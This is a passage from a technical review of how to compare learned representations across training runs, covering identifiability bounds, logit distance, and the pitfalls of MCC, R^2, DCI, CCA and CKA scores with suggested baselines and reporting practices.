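$$\mathrm{SD}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi_y} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'_y}\right]$$

and the same expression with $y_0$ in the two numerators. They repeat the calculation with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged and take the largest value. Two more terms, with a very small weight in the experiments, make the result a proper metric.

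The dissimilarity between two representations is 1 minus the average singular value of the matrix of correlations between their standardised log-ratios, $L^\top f(x)$ and $L'^\top f'(x)$. Two runs with equal distributions score 0. If the distance between the distributions is at most $\varepsilon$, the theorem bounds the dissimilarity by $2n\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. The factor of 2 appears because each log-ratio involves two log-probabilities, and the factor of $n$ comes from summing the errors of the $n$ log-ratios.

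Since the dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2n)$. That limit is 0.25 for two coordinates, 0.0078 for 64, and 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 runs were about 1.55 apart. The distance between the constructed pairs stayed at about 1.32 in every row of the table, so it detects the difference that KL divergence misses.

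The distance between two models' distributions seems to track how dissimilar their representations are, even where the bound is uninformative. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in the plane by direction, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. Each class was a slice of the circle plus the opposite slice. They ran 20 seeds for each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept the runs with more than 90% accuracy. Wider networks learned distributions that were closer on average and varied less, and their representations were more similar. Roeder and colleagues had already found that wider networks learned more similar representations on CIFAR-10, but they did not measure how close the distributions were.

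### Comparing logits

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. A logit is the score $w_y^\top f(x)$ that the softmax turns into a probability. They centre the logits so that they sum to zero for each input, collect them in a vector $u(x)$, and average the squared difference between the two models:

$$d^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x) - u'(x)\rVert^2$$

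This distance also gives unlikely labels full weight. It leads to a direct bound on the usual score:

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{n\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the $n$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. It is the variance of the logits in the direction where they vary least, out of the $n$ directions the model can use. With 50 coordinates and $\mu = 1$, a squared distance of 5 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9.

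KL divergence can also provide a guarantee if neither model ever gives a label a probability below some $\tau$. In that case,

$$d^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

But $\tau$ can't exceed 1 divided by the number of labels. With 100 labels, the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 8,500, so a divergence of 0.001 still allows a squared logit distance of 8.5. With 50,000 tokens, the factor is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on $1/\tau$ can be improved by at most logarithmic factors, and they conclude that the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

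They tested the two distances through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, and others minimised the absolute or squared difference in logits. The table gives the mean canonical correlation between student and teacher for each dataset, averaged over five teachers and five students per teacher.

| Dataset | Coordinates | KL divergence | Absolute logit difference | Squared logit difference |
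|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | 2 | 0.580 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.515 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| SUB (computer-generated bird images), 33 classes | 10 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The students' label accuracy hardly depended on the method. On the bird images it was 0.93 for the KL students and 0.92 for the others. The teachers had also learned to predict which of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour, each bird image showed. A linear classifier predicted the attribute from a teacher's representation with an accuracy of 0.92. Its accuracy was 0.75 or 0.72 with the logit students' representations and 0.06 with the KL students', barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing.

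These results don't completely isolate the effect of the choice of measure. On the synthetic points and the bird images, the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the KL students did. The KL students had not found their best possible fit, so poor optimisation may explain part of the gap. Ordinary retraining is also harder than distillation, because a second run doesn't have the first run's logits.

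### Layers before the last

All these bounds concern the final layer of a softmax model. Nelson and colleagues cover earlier layers and autoencoder latents, but they relax a different part of the exact theorems. Their definition of statistical identifiability lets the representations of two runs differ by up to $\varepsilon$ after an allowed transformation, though it still requires both runs to minimise the loss exactly. Also, $\varepsilon$ bounds the largest difference over all inputs, except a set of probability zero, rather than the average difference. One rare kind of image that the two runs encode very differently is therefore enough to make $\varepsilon$ large.

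Their first theorem splits the network into a part that computes the representation, $f$, and the remaining layers, $g$. It assumes that all optimal runs produce the same final output. With squared error, for example, a flexible enough network outputs the conditional mean of its target, which is unique. Two runs then satisfy $g(f(x)) = g'(f'(x))$, so

$$f(x) = g^{-1}\big(g'(f'(x))\big)$$

If $g$ and $g'$ both preserve distances, so does the map from $f'(x)$ to $f(x)$, which must therefore be rigid. If they stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, the representations match up to a rigid transformation with

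$$\varepsilon = c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L + L^2}$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ are constants that don't depend on the model.

This guarantee weakens quickly because of the square root, which is 0 when $L = 0$ but rises to 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for a distortion of 10%. For a decoder with three leaky ReLU layers and orthogonal weights, Nelson and colleagues bound the distortion factor by $1/\alpha^3$, where $\alpha$ is the slope for negative inputs. Even with $\alpha = 0.9$, which makes the network almost linear, the square root is 0.94. With an ordinary ReLU, $\alpha$ is 0, so there is no bound.

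They acknowledge that the distortion condition is hard to test, since it concerns small steps in every direction from every latent vector. The evidence for it is indirect, in that many popular regularisation methods push networks towards preserving distances. The assumption of a unique output can also fail. If the data vary equally in three directions and a linear autoencoder has only two latents, it can drop any one of the three directions with the same reconstruction error, so different runs may produce different reconstructions.

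### What ICA does to the error

The second theorem of Nelson and colleagues shows that, if two representations match up to an invertible linear map with error $\varepsilon$, whitening each one and applying linear ICA makes them match up to order and sign, with error

$$\varepsilon' = K\varepsilon + K'\varepsilon^2$$

Whitening reduces the linear map to a rotation or reflection, and ICA then finds nearly the same axes in both runs. For small $\varepsilon$, the error after these two steps is roughly proportional to the error before them.

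The constants $K$ and $K'$ depend on the covariance of the representation and on the contrast function, the measure of non-Gaussianity that ICA uses to choose its axes. Either can make the result useless. If the representation has a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, whitening multiplies the errors in that direction by 100. If it is nearly Gaussian in two directions, the contrast function has almost the same value for any pair of axes in their plane, so a small error can rotate the chosen axes by a large angle. The theorem also assumes that ICA has converged well, but ICA algorithms can get stuck at a local optimum. Any of these problems could help explain why ICA closed only part of the gap in the pretrained models.

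### Approximate recovery of the true factors

To conclude that the learned representations are close to the true factors, and not only to each other, we also need an assumption about the process that generated the data. The third theorem of Nelson and colleagues assumes that this process, like the decoder, nearly preserves distances. In their example of a moving white square, a small step to the right turns pixels white on one side and black on the other, and the number of changed pixels is the same wherever the square starts. Varying the size of the square adds distortion, because the same step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one. If the process nearly preserves distances, the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, ICA approximately recovers the factors, up to order and sign.

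Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, had proved a similar result that limits the distortion only on average. Their measure $\Theta$ averages how far the derivatives of the generating process and its inverse are from rotations. A small $\Theta$ is enough because, by a theorem from the study of elastic materials, a map that looks almost like a rotation near every point, even a different rotation at each point, is close to a single rotation and shift as a whole.

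Their method has two steps. Among all the models that reproduce the data distribution, we choose the one whose inverse distorts distances least. Its latents equal the true factors up to a rotation and shift, plus an error of at most a constant times $\Theta$. Applying linear ICA then gives

$$\text{MCC} \ge 1 - C\,\Theta^2$$

The square appears because a small error lowers correlation in proportion to the error's square. If a recovered coordinate is $s + \eta e$, where $s$ and $e$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, its correlation with $s$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}$, or about $1 - \eta^2/2$ when $\eta$ is small. An error with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the correlation only to 0.995. To lower it to 0.6, the average MCC between VAE runs, $\eta$ would have to be about 1.3. The error would then vary more than the factor itself, and the theorem covers only small errors.

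It also does not yet give a practical method. Measuring $\Theta$ requires knowing the true process, and choosing the least distorted model is a hard optimisation problem. The latents must also fill a single connected region with a density that never gets close to zero, which excludes well-separated clusters.

Buchholz and Schölkopf explain why some other exact theorems have no useful approximate version. For example, the assumptions of Kivva and colleagues' theorem allow a ReLU decoder that closely approximates a spiral, and this decoder would be hard to distinguish from a simple rotation using data.

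One experiment used two Gaussian latents and a piecewise affine approximation of a spiral. The VAE started at the correct solution, with the true map as its decoder and the inverse as its encoder. Training moved it away from that solution, and its latents became a rotated or reflected copy of the data. The true latents were identifiable in theory, but their advantage in fit was too small to overcome the VAE's bias towards simple maps. Two such runs might well agree with each other while both miss the true latents.

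### When the model has the wrong structure

A model can also make a false assumption about which variables are independent, as in the chest X-ray example of Li and colleagues. For departures from conditional independence that are too large for their exact theorem, they define the error $\varepsilon$ as the distance between the learned latents and the closest smooth, invertible function of the true ones, and prove that

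$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\kappa P + \hat\kappa \hat P}{c}$$

Here $P$ bounds the effect of the departure from conditional independence in the true process, and $\hat P$ bounds it in the fitted model. The factors $\kappa$ and $\hat\kappa$, which are at least 1, measure how much errors can grow when we work back from the data to the latents. The constant $c$ is large if a change in the latents clearly changes the distribution of the data.

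So the error shrinks as the departure shrinks, and grows when the data depend only weakly on the latents. But $P$, $\kappa$ and $c$ depend on the true latents, so nobody can compute the bound for real X-rays. As with the exact theorem, even an error of zero would not imply affine equivalence.

### Consequences for two real runs

A small logit distance can justify concluding that two runs of a classifier or language model have similar representations, but nearly equal losses or a small KL divergence cannot. Anyone who has both models can compute $d^2$ and $\mu$, but they can compute the canonical correlations just as easily, so the bound is more useful for explaining those correlations than for replacing them. If two runs have a small KL divergence but align badly, the theorem implies that their logits differ, and the unlikely labels are where to check for the difference.

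Real runs often agree better than these bounds require, and the loss alone can't explain why, because models with rearranged clusters can fit equally well. Something in the architecture or the training must make such solutions rare. The experiments with wider networks and with the spiral both suggest a bias towards certain solutions, and Nielsen and colleagues mention the early phase of training as another possible cause. None of these papers proves a theorem that uses such a bias to predict how well two real networks will match. Without such a theorem, a high score for one architecture is weak evidence that another will score as high, even if both reach the same loss.

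## When does a score mislead?

A score can be high for two runs that don't match, or low for two that do, even if the researcher applies every formula correctly. Shruti Joshi, Théo Saulus and colleagues studied such errors in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026). They drew artificial factors, computed a "learned" representation from them with a known formula, and checked whether each score was correct. Because they trained no model, any error had to come from the score. All their tests compare a representation with the true factors, so each failure they found might not affect a comparison of two runs, neither of which is the truth.

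One study concentrated on the scores MCC, $R^2$ and DCI. Of the 62 papers it found on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, 25 relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ and two on DCI.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and the first of these is the part that papers usually quote. To compute it, one trains a model to predict each factor from the latents and records how important each latent was for each prediction. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of latent $i$'s importance that goes to factor $j$, and there are $d$ factors, the latent's score is

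$$D_i = 1 + \frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

A latent's DCI score is 1 if the latent matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average weighted by each latent's importance. Mixing lowers DCI sharply. When importance is measured by the size of a regression weight, two independent latents rotated by 30 degrees have a DCI of only 0.05, although their MCC is 0.866.

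### Correlated latents

Suppose that run A's two latents have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and that run C is run A rotated by 30 degrees. With $c = \cos 30°$ and $s = \sin 30°$, the MCC is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac12\left(\frac{c - s\rho}{\sqrt{1 - 2cs\rho}} + \frac{c + s\rho}{\sqrt{1 + 2cs\rho}}\right)$$

The rotation is the same throughout, but the score depends on $\rho$:

| Correlation between run A's latents | MCC, rotation by 30 degrees | MCC, rotation by 45 degrees |
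|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.866 | 0.707 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.683 |
| 0.9 | 0.936 | 0.599 |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.534 |

When two latents are almost copies of each other, most weighted sums of them are almost copies too. Each latent in the rotated run then correlates strongly with both original latents, so the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) approaches 1 even though the runs are not permutation equivalent.

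The exception is a sum whose weights add up to zero, such as the new latent $0.71a_1 - 0.71a_2$ produced by a 45-degree rotation. It keeps only the small difference between the two latents, which hardly correlates with either. The other new latent still correlates almost perfectly with both, and the MCC falls towards 0.5.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues state as a general result that the MCC of linearly mixed latents tends to 1 at extreme correlations. Their derivation covers only a milder kind of mixing, and the 45-degree rotation is a counterexample to the general claim. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the MCC of two mixed, causally related latents as 1, but this value is only a limit, and the 45-degree rotation is again an exception.

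This failure applies equally to comparisons between two runs, because the formula doesn't require either side to be the ground truth. It matters less for VAEs, whose prior pushes the latents towards independence, than for classifier features, which have no such pressure. With two runs, it is easy to check for by computing the correlations between latents within each run.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* recommends $R^2$ when factors are correlated. $R^2$ is 1 for both rotations in the table at every correlation below 1, but only because it tests affine equivalence and ignores mixing.

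Correlation between latents can also inflate $R^2$ when one run is missing a latent. Suppose run A has two latents with correlation 0.9, and another run keeps the first but replaces the second with noise. The first latent predicts 81% of the variance of the second, so the average $R^2$ for predicting run A is about 0.905. Yao and colleagues derive this effect and conclude that $R^2$ measures predictability, not identifiability. The aligned MCC detects the loss if it includes every dimension, because the two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5.

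We can look for mixing by examining the regression weights instead of the overall fit. For the 30-degree rotation, predicting $a_1$ from run C gives weights of 0.87 and 0.50 however correlated the latents are, whereas permutation equivalence would leave only one non-zero weight. The weight estimates become noisy when the latents are very highly correlated, so this check also needs many inputs.

### Testing dependence instead of correlation

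Yao and colleagues propose T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), a score built on a similar idea. For each learned latent and each true factor, they test whether the latent still depends on that factor once all the other factors are known. A latent that copies factor 1 may correlate with factor 2, but the correlation disappears among inputs with the same value of factor 1. They record the results in a table of zeros and ones. T-MEX is the number of entries that differ from the table the theory predicts, so lower is better.

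In one experiment, a learned latent was supposed to depend only on the first of three correlated factors. Model A was well trained and model B badly trained. Yao and colleagues made model C by mixing the other two factors into model A's latent. The table gives averages over 50 simulated datasets of 4,096 observations each.

| Model | T-MEX | $R^2$, factor 1 | $R^2$, factor 2 | $R^2$, factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
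| A, well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| B, badly trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| C, mixed | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

An $R^2$ of 0.939 would make model C look nearly as good as model A, but T-MEX detected both unwanted dependences in every dataset. When Yao and colleagues used the latents to adjust a causal effect estimate for a confounder, the estimate's error rose and fell with T-MEX, but not with $R^2$.

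The T-MEX score depends on which statistical test is used, and even a perfect model fails some tests by chance. At the 5% level, with two dependences that should be absent, these chance failures can add up to 0.1 to the expected score. T-MEX also counts violations without measuring their size, and it can fail to detect lost information. For example, a latent that stores the square of a factor passes because it depends on that factor alone, even though the factor's sign is lost.

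Applying T-MEX to two runs, with one run's latents treated as the factors, would make most of its tests fail. Real runs never match exactly, and with thousands of inputs even tiny differences would be statistically significant. Regression weights are more informative for this comparison because their magnitudes distinguish small differences from large ones.

### Too few samples

In a sample of size $n$, the correlation between two unrelated variables varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. The MCC matches each latent with one of its best partners among $m$ candidates, and the best of many chance correlations can be large.

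To estimate how large, note that the probability that a normal variable exceeds $t$ standard deviations falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. The largest of $m$ values lies near the point where this probability is $1/m$, which gives $t = \sqrt{2\ln m}$. The MCC of pure noise is therefore roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

This rule of thumb tends to give values that are a little too high, partly because the matching can't pair every latent with the one it correlates with most. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates the same effect with 60 samples of 800 or 6,400 unrelated variables. The formula predicts maximum correlations of about 0.47 and 0.54, so having eight times as many variables raises the predicted maximum only modestly.

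| Latents, $m$ | Samples, $n$ | $m/n$ | Approximate MCC of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues derive this formula too, but they draw a different practical lesson from their experiments, that MCC is unreliable whenever $m/n$ is about 0.1 or more. They report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise at $m/n = 0.5$. Neither figure should be applied to larger experiments. They don't give the number of samples behind the 0.83, but the predictions printed beside their results are consistent with ten latents and 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples, which would mean the 0.83 comes from only 20 samples.

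Even for 20 samples, the reported score looks too high, since ten latents of independent noise should score about 0.4. The paper attributes the excess partly to heavy tails in small samples. That explanation doesn't work, because a correlation can't exceed 1 and its exact distribution for unrelated Gaussian variables has lighter tails than the normal approximation.

The rule about $m/n$ also conflicts with the formula, in which the number of samples matters far more than the number of latents. The second and last rows of the table have the same ratio, but noise scores ten times as high in one as in the other. In the fifth row the ratio is 80 times the rule's limit, but noise still scores only about 0.18, which is enough to distort a low score but not to produce a high one.

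Chance correlations affect comparisons between two runs in the same way, but they are easier to avoid by adding inputs, because those inputs don't need recorded factors. Willetts and Paige matched their latents on half of each test set (5,000 images for MNIST). With 200 latents, noise would score about 0.05, so it can't explain their models' average score of 0.5.

Scoring the matching on new inputs removes most of the remaining inflation. Some remains because MCC averages absolute correlations, so positive and negative chance correlations don't cancel. For unrelated latents, the held-out score averages about $0.8/\sqrt n$ on $n$ inputs, or about 0.04 with 500 inputs. Choosing each pair's sign along with the matching, on the first half of the inputs, would bring that average to zero.

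### Missing latents

A representation that perfectly stores only one of ten independent factors has an MCC of 1. The matching pairs its single latent with that factor, and the average covers only matched pairs, so the nine lost factors don't count. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues found an MCC of 1 however many factors they removed. $R^2$ reflects this loss much better. If it averages over all ten factors, it equals the fraction of factors retained, which is 0.1 here.

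DCI fell steadily in the same experiment, but in theory it has the same weakness as MCC. If no latent can predict a factor, that factor has no importance to distribute, so it drops out of the weighted average, and with unlimited data the score would stay at 1. The fall in the experiment may be due to chance patterns that the predictor found in a finite sample.

Two runs with equally many latents can't show this failure in its original form, because every latent has a partner. It returns in three situations:

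- The runs have different numbers of latents. Ten latents that all have perfect partners among another run's 50 give an MCC of 1, while 40 latents go unmatched. Dividing by the larger number gives 0.2.
- The researcher keeps only the best-matching dimensions after CCA, which leaves out the mismatches by design.
- Both runs have lost the same factor. Their agreement is then real, and no comparison between them can reveal the loss.

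A representation can score lower without losing information when some factors are redundant. *Who Guards the Guardians?* gives the example of a circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so temperature and current determine all four factors, and a representation that stores only those two loses no information.

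In simulations where one factor was the cube of another, $R^2$ and DCI stayed near 1 when the representation left out the redundant factor. When the omitted factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, $R^2$ and DCI fell as if information had been lost, while MCC stayed at 1, as it does whichever factors are missing. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues conclude that no current metric detects this kind of redundancy. The drop in $R^2$ may come from the regression they used, because a flexible enough one, with enough data, should be able to learn that voltage is current times resistance.

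### More latents than factors

Extra latents can raise a score because each factor then has more candidates to match. Suppose the true factors are an object's horizontal and vertical positions, which are independent and have variance 1. A representation has ten latents, each recording position along a different direction, with 18 degrees between neighbours. However these directions are rotated together, one latent lies within 9 degrees of horizontal and another within 9 degrees of vertical. The MCC with the true factors is therefore at least $\cos 9° \approx 0.988$, even though nothing in the representation singles out those two axes.

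DCI can rise for a similar reason. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues linearly mixed five factors into increasing numbers of latents. DCI rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as factors to 0.80 with ten times as many, although the factors remained just as mixed.

If two runs each learn such a fan, with different starting angles, the MCC between them is also at least 0.988. The score accurately measures agreement, because every latent has a near copy in the other run, but it does not show that either run found the true factors.

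Scores can also be too low when several latents jointly represent one factor. For example, a network may store the orientation $\theta$ of an object as $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$, which avoids a jump between 359 and 0 degrees. These two numbers determine the angle. But if all angles between −180 and 180 degrees are equally likely, the correlation of $\theta$ is 0.78 with $\sin\theta$ and 0 with $\cos\theta$, and linear regression on both gives an $R^2$ of only 0.61. In a related simulation, the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to 0.65 with ten, though the factors were still fully recoverable. DCI stayed near 1 because it used a nonlinear predictor.

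Two runs that both store the sine and cosine may not match either. If the second run measures the angle from a zero point 45 degrees away, its latents are $\sin(\theta + 45°)$ and $\cos(\theta + 45°)$. These are the first run's latents rotated by 45 degrees, so the MCC is 0.71 and the aligned MCC is 1. Here the large gap between the two scores means that the pair of latents is stable as a unit but the individual latents are not.

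### Unused latents and overfitted alignments

A VAE often has latents that it doesn't use. The KL term in its training objective is zero for a latent whose encoder output matches the prior for every image, so if a latent doesn't help reconstruction, the loss is lowest when that latent encodes nothing about the image. The encoder's mean for such a latent is almost constant but still fluctuates slightly between images. Correlation ignores scale, so MCC gives these fluctuations as much weight as the variation in any other latent.

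Suppose two runs each have ten latents. Two of these have variance 1 and match perfectly across the runs, while the other eight have variance 0.001 and are unrelated. The MCC is about 0.2, while $R^2$ over the total variance is 0.996. The low MCC is misleading if the question is whether the runs encode the same information. It is sensible to set a variance threshold in advance and drop the latents that fall below it in each run separately. Choosing the latents that match best would bias the score upwards.

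Willetts and Paige kept only the best dimensions after CCA. This also leaves out noisy latents, but CCA overfits much more easily than one-to-one matching.

With too few samples, canonical correlation analysis can give perfect correlations between unrelated representations. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) cites a proof that, when two sets of p and q variables are measured on n samples and p + q is greater than n, at least p + q − n canonical correlations are exactly 1, whatever the data. For two runs with 200 latents each and 300 images, at least 100 of the 200 correlations are 1. If we keep the 20 highest, the aligned MCC on those images is 1 even if the runs have nothing in common.

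Adding images removes the false perfect correlations but not the inflation. By a standard result on large random matrices, the largest canonical correlation between two unrelated sets of $m$ Gaussian latents is about

$$2\sqrt{\frac mn\Big(1 - \frac mn\Big)}$$

as long as $m/n$ is below one half. For 200 latents and 5,000 images this is 0.39, compared with 0.05 for the MCC of the same noise. The ratio $m/n$, which is a poor guide to the reliability of MCC, is therefore the right thing to check for CCA. It is also the right one for linear regression, where noise gives an $R^2$ of about $m/n$ on the images used for fitting.

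The energy-based models in *ICE-BeeM* had 3,072 features on CIFAR-10. Aligning two of them on half of the 10,000 test images would make at least 1,144 canonical correlations equal to 1, so only the score on the other half would be informative.

Statisticians who use CCA on genetic and medical data have also found that correlations computed on the fitting samples include chance associations. *A framework for interpretation and testing of sparse canonical correlations* (2023) therefore recommends computing them on held-out samples. *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* (2025) cites a similar problem in neuroscience, where correlations found on training data did not match those on new data.

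However, a held-out score can be too low. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, prove that if the numbers of variables grow in proportion to the number of samples, the directions CCA finds don't converge to the true ones. Applying slightly wrong directions to new images understates whatever agreement exists. A low held-out score from a few hundred images may therefore only mean that the alignment needed more data. To check, one can repeat the fit with increasing numbers of images and see whether the score is still rising.

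### Baselines

The surest way to learn what a score of 0.4 is worth is to compute the same score where the right answer is zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a simple way to do this for any two models. They keep the first model's table of representations as it is and shuffle the rows of the second, so that each input is paired with the wrong partner. Everything else about the two representations stays the same, including the correlations between latents. They repeat this 200 times and take the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

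$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

If the raw score is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.3, the corrected score is 0.43. A perfect match still scores 1.

The shuffled comparison needs to repeat every choice made in the real one. If a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and reports the best pair, the best score rises with the number of pairs, even for noise. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all the layers and take the maximum again each time. Similarly, a researcher who keeps only the best 20 dimensions needs to select the best 20 again after each shuffle.

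This correction changed how Gröger and colleagues interpreted a well-known earlier finding that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. They recomputed the scores for 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares two representations as wholes and ignores rotations. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours still increased with ability, with a correlation near 0.85.

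Shuffling requires interchangeable inputs, and frames from one video or words from one document are not interchangeable. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples need restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping.

A shuffled baseline also rules out only chance. The two runs with correlated latents and an MCC of 0.991 would easily pass it because they are related, though not by a permutation. To measure the MCC that mixing alone produces, one can apply a random rotation to a single run's latents and compute the MCC between the rotated and original latents. If random rotations typically score 0.9, an MCC of 0.9 between two runs is no evidence that individual latents match.

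A careful report of agreement between runs would therefore do the following:

1. Give the number of latents, the number of inputs used for fitting and for scoring, and the number of dimensions kept.
2. Score the matching or alignment on held-out inputs, with the signs fixed as well.
3. Put the shuffled baseline next to every score, and the random-rotation baseline next to every MCC.
4. Report the correlations between latents within each run.
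5. Report MCC together with an aligned score over all dimensions, and $R^2$ in both directions.
6. State the rule for dropping unused latents and how many each run lost.
7. Show the scores of individual latents and of individual pairs of runs, not only the average.

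## Are affine maps and permutations the right equivalences?

Affine and permutation equivalence each suit only some models and purposes. Affine equivalence may be too loose, because it ignores how strongly each latent varies. Permutation equivalence may be too strict, because two runs fail it if they record the same quantity on differently curved scales. For some purposes, comparing coordinates at all may be a mistake.

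### The case for keeping scale

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues that a similarity measure should ignore rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, but not every invertible linear map.

One practical objection to treating representations as the same when an invertible linear map relates them is that, with few inputs, very different codes can count as identical. Suppose two runs with three latents encode the same three images. Write their codes as 3 × 3 matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image. If both matrices are invertible, then $X(X^{-1}Y) = Y$, so the invertible linear map $X^{-1}Y$ turns one run's codes into the other's. A measure unaffected by such maps must therefore rate the two runs as identical. The same happens whenever a representation has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs and each run's codes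 are linearly independent. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some layers of convolutional networks have more neurons than the training set has examples.

They also argue that scale carries information. Networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, so the distances between examples are similar too. A measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps misses this similarity. Suppose two runs each have two independent latents, with variances 100 and 1. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0 whether the runs agree only on the first latent or only on the second. The aligned MCC is therefore 0.5 in both cases, although the runs share 99% of their variance in the first case and 1% in the second.

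Kornblith and colleagues propose centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. After subtracting each latent's mean, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every latent in one run and every latent in the other, apart from a constant that cancels. It also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. These matrices contain the dot products between the codes of every pair of inputs, so CKA compares how the two runs arrange the inputs relative to each other. In the example above, CKA is 0.9999 if the runs agree on the first latent and 0.0001 if they agree on the second.

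Rotations preserve dot products, distances and angles. They also preserve the length of a probe's weight vector, so a probe trained with the usual penalty on squared weights works equally well before and after a rotation.

CKA ignores rotations but not separate rescalings of each latent, so it is not a compromise between affine and permutation equivalence. Of the four runs compared earlier, run C is a rotation of run A and has a CKA of 1 with it. Run B is permutation equivalent to run A but has a CKA of only 0.75 with it, because run B doubles one latent and halves the other. A measure that also ignored each latent's units would not be a compromise either, because it would ignore every invertible linear map. Every such map is a rotation or reflection, then a separate rescaling of each coordinate, then another rotation or reflection.

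To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the one in the same position. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. The mean canonical correlation found it 1.4% of the time and the mean squared canonical correlation 10.6%, while guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

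This result is weaker evidence against CCA than it looks. Every measure passed the same test on Transformers, whose layers are all equally wide, and mean squared canonical correlation was among the best. The test also involves finding the matching layer, which is a different task from deciding whether two runs agree within one layer.

CKA remains defined when there are few inputs, but chance can still inflate it. For two unrelated representations, each with $m$ independent Gaussian latents of equal variance, CKA on $n$ inputs is about $m/(m+n)$, or about 0.5 when there are as many latents as inputs. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) points out that CKA also depends on how many neurons carry each feature. Suppose one network has one neuron for each of two independent features, and another has nine copies of the first neuron and one of the second. Each network's neurons are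 exact linear functions of the other's, but the CKA is 0.78.

### Ignoring only what the model leaves open

Nielsen and colleagues argue instead that a measure should ignore exactly those transformations that leave the model's distribution unchanged. For a softmax model that meets the diversity condition, these are the invertible linear maps, because the label vectors can compensate for any of them. For any photograph, the two classifiers of cats, dogs and horses in the earlier example give the same probabilities, but the CKA between the two runs is only 0.72 if the first run's coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. By this principle, the score should be 1, because the two models have the same distribution.

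The principle also resolves the objection about small samples. Affine equivalence must hold for every possible input, so a small sample limits the test but doesn't make the definition trivial.

For other kinds of model, the principle gives different answers:

- For a plain VAE whose decoder meets the conditions of Kivva and colleagues, only rotations and reflections remain. A measure that ignores rotations but not scale is then the right one.
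- For an autoencoder whose decoder nearly preserves distances, Nelson and colleagues prove that the representations match approximately up to a rigid transformation.
- For an iVAE with enough labels and Gaussian latents whose means and variances change, the remaining changes are those allowed by permutation equivalence.
- In a hidden layer with ReLU activations, one can reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number, but one can't usually rotate them.

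Kornblith and colleagues counter that the likelihood determines which representations a model could learn, and gradient descent then selects one of them. If the initial weights are Gaussian, training is just as likely to follow a given path as a rotated copy of it, whereas other linear maps change the probability. Two runs may therefore agree more closely than the likelihood alone guarantees.

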